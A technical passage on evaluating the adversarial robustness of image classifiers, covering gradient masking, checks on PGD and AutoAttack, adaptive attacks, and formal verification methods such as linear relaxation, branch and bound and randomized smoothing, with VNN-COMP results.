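An attack whose gradients point the right way can still give a false result if it stops too soon. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an excessive penalty on large weights. Under five steps of PGD, it kept 7.1% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for a network without the penalty. At 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%. The penalty had only slowed the attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that making each attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust.

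The obvious remedy is to take more steps. If each step takes a lot of computation, a better starting point can help. Lee and Chandrakasan compute the gradient at the image and again a short distance away in a random direction. The difference between the two gradients tends to point in directions where the slope changes fastest, and they start PGD in such a direction. With five gradient computations, including the two used to choose the start, accuracy was 4.8% instead of 7.1%. With a related method, it was 3.6%. Both are still first-order attacks because they estimate curvature from gradients at the points they visit.

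Slow convergence and vanishing loss can distort the same experiment in opposite directions. Lee and Chandrakasan pruned weights from a large network, with and without a weight penalty. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy dropped by more than 25 points without the penalty and rose by 3.5 points with it, so pruning seemed to harm robustness in the first case and improve it in the second. Under the corrected attacks, accuracy fell by less than one point without the penalty and rose by less than 0.4 points with it, which shows that pruning had hardly affected robustness in either case.

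### Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking if it uses a weak attack. Training against FGSM takes much less computation than training against PGD, but the network can reduce its training loss without becoming robust, by bending the loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, which suggests that the networks had learned to recognize the perturbation itself. Their accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, was 0%. A large difference in accuracy between one-step and multi-step attacks is therefore a sign of misleading gradients, and the remedy is to evaluate with a multi-step attack from random starts. Random starts help because the gradients may be misleading only close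 to the original image.

Training on single-step examples doesn't always cause gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues studied two defences that did not rely on masking, and one of them was trained partly on single-step attacks. Its designers had tested it with a strong multi-step attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, which held up. Networks trained against PGD kept over 70% accuracy at the same ε.

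### Checks in the order to run them

An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which of these causes is present, so it makes sense to start with checks that don't require knowing the network's design.

The evaluator repeats the attack with ten times as many steps and compares the results. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on when the attack converged. If accuracy drops substantially, the original attack had not converged. The evaluator tests the number of restarts in the same way, and also runs FGSM, because a single step should never beat a properly tuned multi-step attack.

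If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1, the adversary can turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy must then be zero unless the network gives the same answer to every image, so if an attack on any other network leaves accuracy above zero, the attack has failed. Robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one.

The ballot networks failed both tests. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, a 20-layer network, on 1,000 images that it classified correctly before the attack. The attack in the last column uses the difference between the scores as the loss, and the others use cross-entropy.

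| ε | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Auto-PGD, score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 75.1% | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 66.8% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 64.2% | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 48.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

PGD left accuracy at 16.6% for every ε, even when ε was unlimited. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the same network's gradient at the first step was exactly zero for 179, so PGD was probably stuck on such images from the start. Auto-PGD became less effective as ε grew, possibly because its first step is 2ε long and can move an image to a point where the gradient is zero.

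At ε = 255/255, Auto-PGD did worse than an attack that doesn't use the network at all. Half the images were filled bubbles and half were empty. Replacing them all with the same grey square would have left 50% accuracy, since the network would give every square the same answer, but Auto-PGD left 64.4%. On a version of the network trained without ambiguous marks, PGD and Auto-PGD both left 100% accuracy, while FGSM left 0%. Changing the loss fixed the problem on both networks.

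Passing this check shows only that the attack works at a large ε. In the running example, when the interval is widened to [−4, 4], every PGD run reaches a loss of at least 2.95, which counts as a failure of the model. PGD therefore passes the check, but it still misses the spike on the original interval.

**Attacks that don't use the network's gradient.** Athalye and colleagues recommend testing at least 100,000 random points in the perturbation set for images that the gradient attack failed to break. If any of them causes an error, the gradient attack should be improved. Random search is very inefficient in high dimensions, so finding no errors is only weak evidence of robustness.

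A transferred attack is a more demanding test. The evaluator trains a second network on the same data, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on the network under evaluation. A white-box attacker could do the same, so a white-box attack that lowers accuracy less than a transferred one has missed adversarial examples. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed this problem, since transferred examples left 67% accuracy and the white-box attack left 80%.

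*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example using image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the network samples a class from its predicted probabilities and gets a reward if the class is correct. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after ordinary training. But adversarial examples made on ordinary networks transferred to it effectively, which shows that PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

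Zou and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that are smaller and change direction erratically. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so the erratic direction probably matters more. Their combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training kept 36.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. They also report better results against transferred and query-based attacks, which is stronger evidence of robustness because masking alone could produce an advantage under Auto-PGD.

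**Indicators of a failed run.** *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns warnings like these into six automated measurements. Two repeat checks already described, one for an attack that fails even without a limit on ε and one for a transferred attack that works on its source network but not on the target. Three of the other four detect gradients that are zero or missing, a loss that varies erratically between nearby points, and a loss that is still improving when the run ends.

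The sixth indicator detects a simple bug in which an attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that the network classifies correctly. Saving the point with the highest cross-entropy does not always prevent this, so the program should check the predicted class at every step and save any misclassified point.

**A planted example.** None of the checks so far tests the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replace only the network's last layer with a two-class classifier, which they train to put the original image and points around it in one class and at least one chosen point at the edge of the perturbation set in the other. The chosen point is then an adversarial example by construction, so if the same attack fails on the modified network,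 the attack is at fault.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences that other researchers had later broken. For eleven of them, the attack in the original paper failed the test, whereas the stronger attacks that broke the defences passed it. Running the test before publication would therefore have shown most of the designers that their attacks were too weak. A weak attack can still pass, because the new last layer changes the search problem. The attack can find the planted point but miss an adversarial example of the original network, particularly if the original last layer causes the masking.

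### Whether the path of an attack reveals robustness

The curves an attack produces as it runs are useful for finding faults but are a poor measure of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. He compared a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 with one trained at ε = 0.2.

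At ε = 0.2, the two networks kept 8.4% and 68.2% accuracy under attack. Their average loss curves looked similar, with final values only 0.05 apart. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, however, because he recorded those curves at ε = 0.1. At that size the networks kept 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so similar curves are to be expected. The curves do show that attacking a network at one ε reveals little about its robustness at another.

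The gradient alignment result is more informative. Durgule measured how closely the direction of each gradient matched that of the previous one, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the start of the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at ε = 0.2. The second network was more robust, even though its gradients were more erratic. Erratic gradients therefore don't prove that a network is masking its gradients, though they can be a reason to try another attack, as with the networks of Zou and colleagues.

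Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks best. That is partly true by definition, because the share of images with no error in all 20 steps is the accuracy under that attack. All these results come from one dataset and one small architecture.

### AutoAttack

Designers who choose step sizes, losses and additional attacks by hand can make mistakes or pick settings that favour their defence. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, in the same paper as Auto-PGD. The attacks cover each other's weaknesses, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

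Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss comes first, but it can fail if the loss vanishes.

The second part runs Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form it is

−(z_true − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_true is the score of the true class. Suppose the three highest scores are 10, 4 and 1, and the true class has the 10. The ratio is −6/9, or about −0.67. If all the scores were ten times larger it would still be −0.67, whereas the cross-entropy would fall from about 0.003 to less than 10⁻²⁵. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at several wrong classes in turn. The ratio needs a third class, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator for their two-class ballot networks.

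The third part, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, rather than maximizing a loss within the ball. At each step it approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and moves towards it. This can succeed where climbing the loss leads to a local maximum that doesn't change the prediction.

Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image, is the only part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. It is usually weaker than the other three attacks on a network with good gradients, but gradient masking cannot hinder it in the same way. This is why it beat both PGD and Auto-PGD on the MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues.

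Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard for measuring robustness, but cite evidence that it significantly overestimates the robustness of some defences that combine several networks. Three of its four attacks need useful gradients. If a defence blocks those gradients, the result depends on the fourth, Square Attack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

No fixed set of attacks can cover every defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, the attack must be redesigned. They compare this final attack to evaluating a model on test data, which must also come after all the choices about the model.

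Defense-GAN replaces each input with a similar image that its generator can produce. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues first searched directly among the generator's possible images for one close to the original that the network misclassifies. This avoids the troublesome gradient through the replacement step, and a perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues found such images, but the defence as implemented cleans its inputs imperfectly and altered the images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, based on BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy comes from flaws in the cleaning process, and they report 0% accuracy for the idea behind the defence.

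Designers who try to attack their own defence may not try hard enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen recently published defences whose papers had attempted adaptive evaluations, and circumvented all of them. The need for adaptive attacks was well known by then, and the designers had attacked their own defences, but not with the methods that would break them.

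An evaluator should start by attacking the mechanism that is supposed to make the defence work. If the defence detects adversarial inputs, the attack has to fool the detector and the classifier at the same time. If it averages the outputs of several networks, the attack's loss should use the averaged output. A simple attack on the whole defence is usually a better start than a complicated one, because if it fails, the reason is easier to find.

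### RobustBench and the remaining uncertainty

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still used it as the record of the field's progress in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They say that after a decade of work, neural networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision. Mahmood and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 70.7% for a recent state-of-the-art defence on CIFAR-10, while Salvatore and colleagues report 0% for an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

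Using the same attack on every entry makes the scores easier to compare, but Salvatore and colleagues note that each score is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The bound may be looser for some networks than for others, so a small lead on the leaderboard doesn't prove that one network is more robust.

The same applies to an evaluation that passes every check. Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledge that their three causes may not be the only ones, because on one MNIST network their corrected attack still left the network with higher accuracy than an exact method did. In the running example, a search of 100,000 random points would find the spike in L, but 93% of the time it would miss a spike of the same height and a thousandth of the width. PGD would give no sign of the narrower spike either, since its gradients would all be correct and every run would converge. Passing the checks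 rules out the known reasons for an attack to fail, but the loss the attack finds is still only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

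## Computing an upper bound on the loss

A verifier derives an upper bound from the weights. It works layer by layer, computing the values each unit could take across the perturbation set. To keep the calculation manageable, it includes every possible value along with some that cannot occur, so the highest loss it computes is at least the true maximum.

The running example is small enough to work by hand. In terms of its four ReLUs,

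L(δ) = 1 + 5000A − 9999.5B + 5000C + 0.5D,

where A = ReLU(δ − 0.099), B = ReLU(δ − 0.1), C = ReLU(δ − 0.101) and D = ReLU(0.1 − δ). The weight on B combines −10,000 from the spike with 0.5 from the absolute value. Without the spike, L₀(δ) = 1 + 0.5B + 0.5D. The perturbation set is still the interval from −1 to 1, and a loss above 2.5 still counts as a failure.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. For a weighted sum, the upper end of the range uses the upper end of each term with a positive weight and the lower end of each term with a negative weight. A ReLU raises any negative end to zero. With δ between −1 and 1, the ranges are:

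| ReLU | Range of its input | Range of its output |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.099 to 0.901 | 0 to 0.901 |
| B | −1.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
| C | −1.101 to 0.899 | 0 to 0.899 |
| D | −0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |

Both weights in L₀ are positive, so its upper bound is

1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 2.0.

The bound of 2.0 is higher than the true maximum of 1.55, but it is still below 2.5, so this short calculation proves that L₀ never fails. The bound is too high because B reaches 0.9 only at δ = 1 and D reaches 1.1 only at δ = −1, and the ranges leave out the fact that both units depend on the same δ.

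On L, the same omission makes the bound useless:

1 + 5000 × 0.901 − 9999.5 × 0 + 5000 × 0.899 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 9001.55.

This sum combines A = 0.901, which requires δ = 1, with B = 0, which requires δ to be at most 0.1. In the real network, B cancels A and C almost everywhere, but interval propagation doesn't account for the cancellation.

As Tjeng and colleagues note, the ranges entering the first layer of ReLUs are the best possible for an ℓ∞ ball, because each pixel moves independently of the others. Errors begin after that layer and compound. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1. If every input can move by r, the interval bound on the unit's sum moves by 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r, so three such layers can widen the ranges a thousandfold, although ReLUs that stay off over the whole range narrow them again. The true movement is usually much smaller, since no single perturbation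 pushes every unit to its worst value at once.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Let z be the number entering a ReLU, y the number leaving it, and l and u the ends of the range of z. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Such ReLUs are stable and need no approximation. An unstable ReLU has l below 0 and u above 0, so its graph has a kink inside the range. The relaxation encloses that graph in a triangle:

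y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the third inequality keeps y on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle allows y to be as high as 0.5 at z = 0, where the real ReLU outputs 0.

In L, the units A, C and D have positive weights, so the upper side of the triangle matters for them. B has a negative weight, so its lower sides matter. Putting in the ranges from the table gives

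- A ≤ 0.901(δ + 1)/2 = 0.4505(δ + 1),
- C ≤ 0.899(δ + 1)/2 = 0.4495(δ + 1),
- D ≤ 1.1(1 − δ)/2 = 0.55(1 − δ), and
- B ≥ max(0, δ − 0.1).

Multiplying by the weights and adding up,

L(δ) ≤ 1 + 4500(δ + 1) + 0.275(1 − δ) − 9999.5 max(0, δ − 0.1).

The right-hand side rises until δ = 0.1 and falls afterwards. Its maximum is 1 + 4950 + 0.2475, or 4951.25 after rounding. For L₀, the same method gives 1.5 − 0.05δ, whose maximum over the interval is 1.55, exactly the true value.

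A bound of 4951.25 is still useless as a certificate for a loss that never exceeds 6. But the relaxation peaks at δ = 0.1, and evaluating the real loss there gives 6, which proves that L fails. One calculation from the weights thus finds the spike that 100 PGD restarts with small steps miss about 90% of the time. On a large network, the peak of the relaxation may not be an adversarial example, but it can still be a good place to look for one.

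Maximizing over all the triangles at once means solving a linear program, which takes too long on large networks. CROWN and its successors use a faster version that keeps only one line above and one below each unstable ReLU. Substituting these lines backwards from the output to the input gives a single linear function of the pixels that lies above the loss throughout the ball. The maximum of this function over an ℓ∞ ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of its absolute slopes. FGSM uses the same formula, but it is exact here because the function is linear.

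The lower line can be y ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1. On L, setting α = 0 for unit B gives a bound of 9001, and α = 1 gives 11,001. With α close to 0.45, the upward and downward slopes cancel and the bound falls to 4951.25, the same as the linear program's. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, finds good values of α by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in the competition report of Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Gradients are much safer here than in an attack because every α gives a valid bound, even if the search gets stuck and the bound is looser than it could be.

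### Mixed-integer programming

To get the exact maximum, a verifier has to respect the kink. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the inequalities force y = z, so the ReLU is on. If a = 0, they force y = 0, so it is off. Everything else in the network is linear, so a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs can maximize the loss exactly. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities are least restrictive at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where they reduce to the upper side of the triangle. The relaxation is therefore the exact problem without the requirement that a be a whole number.

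All four ReLUs in L are unstable, so each gets such a variable. These are the combinations that occur on the interval:

| Range of δ | ReLUs that are on | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.099 | D | 1.55 |
| 0.099 to 0.1 | A, D | 6 |
| 0.1 to 0.101 | A, B | 6 |
| 0.101 to 1 | A, B, C | 1.45 |

The maximum is 6. Real solvers avoid listing every combination by using the relaxation to discard many at once, and this works much better when l and u are close together.

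Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, measured the effect of tightening the range of values each unit can take. They looked for the smallest change to an MNIST digit that produced a chosen wrong answer. On a network with 70 hidden units, their solver found a provably smallest change within 300 seconds for 7% of the digits. When they tightened the ranges in advance by solving two smaller problems for each unit, one for its highest value and one for its lowest, the share rose to 67%. Somewhat larger networks still took an hour or more per digit.

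Tightening every range this way takes time, so Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programs only for ReLUs that still look unstable. They also compute the ranges only over the perturbation set. When they instead used ranges that held for every valid image, the average time on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image. With these improvements they verified networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were stable.

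A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the question open, just as an incomplete one does, but a complete verifier can answer more queries when given more time.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now organize the search themselves instead of handing the whole problem to a general solver. To decide whether the loss can exceed a threshold, a verifier repeats the following steps:

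1. Compute an upper bound for the current region by linear relaxation.
2. If the bound is below the threshold, discard the region, which is now certified.
3. Otherwise, run an attack there. If it finds a loss above the threshold, stop and return the adversarial input.
4. If the attack fails too, split the region in two and treat each part in the same way.

The usual split fixes one unstable ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other. A ReLU network has finitely many ReLUs, so the process ends, although it may take impractically long. When no regions remain, the whole set is certified.

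On L, fixing B on or off divides the interval at δ = 0.1. In the left part, from −1 to 0.1, units B and C are off and D is on. Only A is unstable, and its input now ranges from −1.099 to 0.001, so its triangle is very thin:

L(δ) ≤ 1 + 0.5(0.1 − δ) + 5000 × 0.001(δ + 1)/1.1.

The maximum is at δ = 0.1, where the three terms are 1, 0 and 5, so the bound is 6. In the right part, from 0.1 to 1, A and B are on, D is off, and only C is unstable:

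L(δ) ≤ 1 + 5000(δ − 0.099) − 9999.5(δ − 0.1) + 5000 × 0.899(δ − 0.1)/0.9.

This falls steadily from 6 at δ = 0.1 to 1.45 at δ = 1. Both parts have an upper bound of 6, which the loss reaches at δ = 0.1, so the gap is zero after one split.

The improvement comes from recomputing the ranges inside each part. If the verifier fixed B but kept the old ranges for A and C, the bound would fall only from 4951.25 to 4951. On a deep network, recomputing every range after every split takes a lot of computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a new α,β-CROWN component that tightens these ranges during the search. Its developers say it cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

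The bound also depends on the choice of split. Splitting the running example's interval in the middle, at δ = 0, gives a bound of 901.05, while fixing A or C gives 10.99 and fixing B or D gives 6. A lookahead strategy tries candidate splits and compares the resulting bounds before choosing one. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a general recipe for adding lookahead to any branch-and-bound verifier, and show that one of the best existing rules for choosing splits is a special case of it. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of values without removing any possible ones.

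### Certified training and its effect on accuracy

These methods work best when few ReLUs are unstable and large weights don't cancel each other. Ordinary training encourages neither, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training images. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same loss, even if one is far harder to verify.

A loose bound can come from the way the weights express a function, even when the function itself is robust. The tool ReluSplitter, for example, rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of a set of queries that included such rewritten networks, and no other verifier solved more than 35%.

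Adversarial training lowers only the loss that an attack finds, so networks that resist PGD may still have very loose upper bounds. Certified training lowers an upper bound instead. In the simplest version, the training program passes each image's perturbation set through the network as intervals and computes a lower bound m_k on the correct class's lead over each wrong class k. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the upper bound U = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)). This pushes the network towards stable ReLUs and away from large weights whose effects cancel.

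Training and evaluation can use different bounds. An evaluator can apply branch and bound to a network trained with intervals and certify more images than the intervals could. Training can also combine PGD with the interval bound. One network in the 2025 competition was trained mainly with PGD, with the interval bound added to the loss at a weight of 0.01.

Certified training reduces ordinary accuracy because it rules out functions that are accurate, and perhaps even robust, but that the training bound cannot certify. The drop is small on MNIST, where Wong and Kolter's certifiably trained network still classified over 98% of unaltered digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 the drop grows quickly with ε. The best published results up to about 2024 were roughly 80% ordinary accuracy and a little over 60% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, and a little over 50% and about 35% at 8/255. An ordinary network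 classifies about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certified training at 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by around 40 percentage points.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the weights by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, passes the noisy image to the original network, and predicts the class that the network would output most often over all possible noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if this class has probability p above one half, the smoothed prediction cannot change for any perturbation with Euclidean length below

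σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The theorem holds because a small shift of the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy images. For a given p, the network most sensitive to a shift is one that divides the input space with a flat boundary. For that network, a shift of length r can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ, and the drop is no larger for any other network. Averaging over noise therefore limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ, whatever the weights are.

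An evaluator has to estimate p by sampling. Unlike a maximum, a probability can be estimated from random samples with a stated error, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the evaluator can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, which is the largest any image can get from that many samples.

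The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. In the running example, L exceeds 2.5 on a stretch 0.0014 wide. With noise of σ = 0.5 around δ = 0, a noisy point lands there about 0.11% of the time, so the smoothed answer is "no failure" with p = 0.9989. The certified radius is 1.53, which covers the whole interval from −1 to 1. The certificate is correct, but the original L still fails at δ = 0.1. An evaluator computing a gap must attack the smoothed classifier too, rather than compare its certificate with an attack on the original network.

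Smoothing's big practical advantage is that it works for networks of any size or design, because it uses only their outputs. Its drawbacks are that each certificate takes thousands of network evaluations, the network loses accuracy on noisy images, and the guarantee is in the ℓ2 norm. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.64 has ε = 0.64/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. This is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and less than half of 1/255 for an ImageNet image (150,528 values).

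### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same queries, using rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. The table shows its results on six sets of queries from 2025, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues. "Broken" means the verifier found an allowed input that violates the property.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries | Certified | Broken | Undecided |
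|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators with a distance check | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
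| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows how much the methods have improved. Its networks are the ones on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the verifier settled every query about it. VGG-16 is larger still, but some of its queries let the adversary change only one randomly chosen pixel, while others allow changes to every pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, yet the verifier did not settle more than a third of their queries at ε = 1/255. Every input can vary in those queries, and a transformer contains operations that are harder to enclose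 between straight lines than a ReLU.

These shares are not robust accuracies, because the organizers of each set chose the images. For the transformers, they dropped every image that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple bound could certify. Given 100 seconds per image, the verifier certified 125 of the remaining 200 and broke none. The CIFAR-100 set also leaves out images that plain CROWN can certify. Its networks were trained with CROWN, so they are easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

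A verifier can also solve a high share of queries mostly by finding adversarial examples. On another set of image classifiers, with about 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 85% of 180 queries, certifying robustness in 22 and finding adversarial examples in 131.

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,618 queries about 553 networks. The vision transformers and VGG-16 moved into the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants, so more teams apparently expect to handle them. A deliberately simple program placed ninth. It runs PGD, then plain linear relaxation with optimized slopes, and stops if neither settles the query. An evaluator can try such a program before spending time on a complicated verifier.

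Methods for other perturbation sets have also improved. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an adversary who can change any five pixels to any valid value. On a 28 × 28 image there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose the pixels. The method groups many choices together, bounds each group with a linear relaxation, and splits only the groups it cannot certify. It verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier method, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, compared with 61.4%. The tests used small images and 13 fairly simple networks.

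Language models remain far beyond this scale. The competition's only text benchmark uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. Its input is 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence. The verifier analyses only the classifier, not the language model.

### Errors in certificates

Proofs of bounds usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. At δ = 1, the terms in L that cancel are as large as 9,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so the computed loss could differ from 1.45 by around that much. If a certificate clears its threshold by less than the rounding error, it guarantees nothing about the program people run. Some verifiers account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, claim that its bounds remain valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

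Rounding also affects adversarial inputs. In 2025 the competition's organizers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The 2026 rules deal with this more carefully. An adversarial input must lie in the perturbation set exactly, and the organizers run it through the network on a fixed software version. If the output violates the property exactly, the input refutes any claim that the property holds. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the team still gets its points, but the input cannot refute another verifier's certificate. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the reference program.

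Bugs are the more serious risk, because a false certificate looks just like a real one and is harder to check than an adversarial input. In one 2026 entry, a late bug corrupted the adversarial inputs and the organizers' check rejected them, which is partly why the entry came last.

SoundnessBench, a set of queries written by the α,β-CROWN team, tests for this. Each query is built to have an adversarial input that PGD has difficulty finding. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found adversarial inputs for all 50 queries. Two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and CORA, labeled 12 and 18 of the queries as certified. The competition counted those results as wrong when it allowed the small tolerance and as correct when it did not, so rounding may explain some of them. The benchmark's designers, however, treat any such result as a likely bug.

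Some programs also report "verified" without a proof. SobolBox samples points, improves the most promising ones by local search, and reports that a property holds if all the outputs it has found stay within the limits. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 queries about the small text classifiers, SobolBox returned "verified" about 800 times. With the small tolerance, the organizers judged roughly half of those verdicts wrong. These errors show that the indistinguishability argument applies in practice, even with only 30 inputs.

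On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV claimed 190 of 200 certificates in 2025, and 19 of those were wrong under the same scoring. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it probably used that method there. An evaluator should therefore check which mode a verifier ran in before treating its output as an upper bound.

An attack can help test a verifier. If any attack finds a loss above the proved bound, the verifier, the attack code or the description of the perturbation set has an error. ACT, another 2026 entry, applies this idea inside the network by checking whether the values from sampled inputs stay within the computed ranges. Passing such tests does not prove that a bound is right.

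A verifier gives better protection if it writes out its proof, so that a much simpler program can check each step. These proofs can be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) shortened them by 37% to 82% and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require them. The need for them may grow as software tools write more of the verifiers' code. An AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, over two months.

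Even a correct proof covers only the perturbation set in the query. The text benchmark encloses the generated rewordings of each sentence in a numerical box, and other rewordings may fall outside it. Another 2025 benchmark tests small movements of an indoor camera. α,β-CROWN certified 94 of its 100 queries, but the camera typically moved a hundredth of a millimetre or rotated 0.00025 degrees, much less than a camera on a moving robot would.

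## How much PGD misses when the answer is known

A complete verifier makes it possible to count PGD's misses, the images that have an adversarial input but survived the attack.

### Exact answers on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For five networks, the verifier determined whether each image had an adversarial example. Four of these networks share a convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs and were trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method, each for a different ε. The fifth is a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained adversarially with PGD.

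| Training and ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact adversarial error | Best earlier certificate | Breakable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 11% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 18% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 21% |
| Certified, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 43% |
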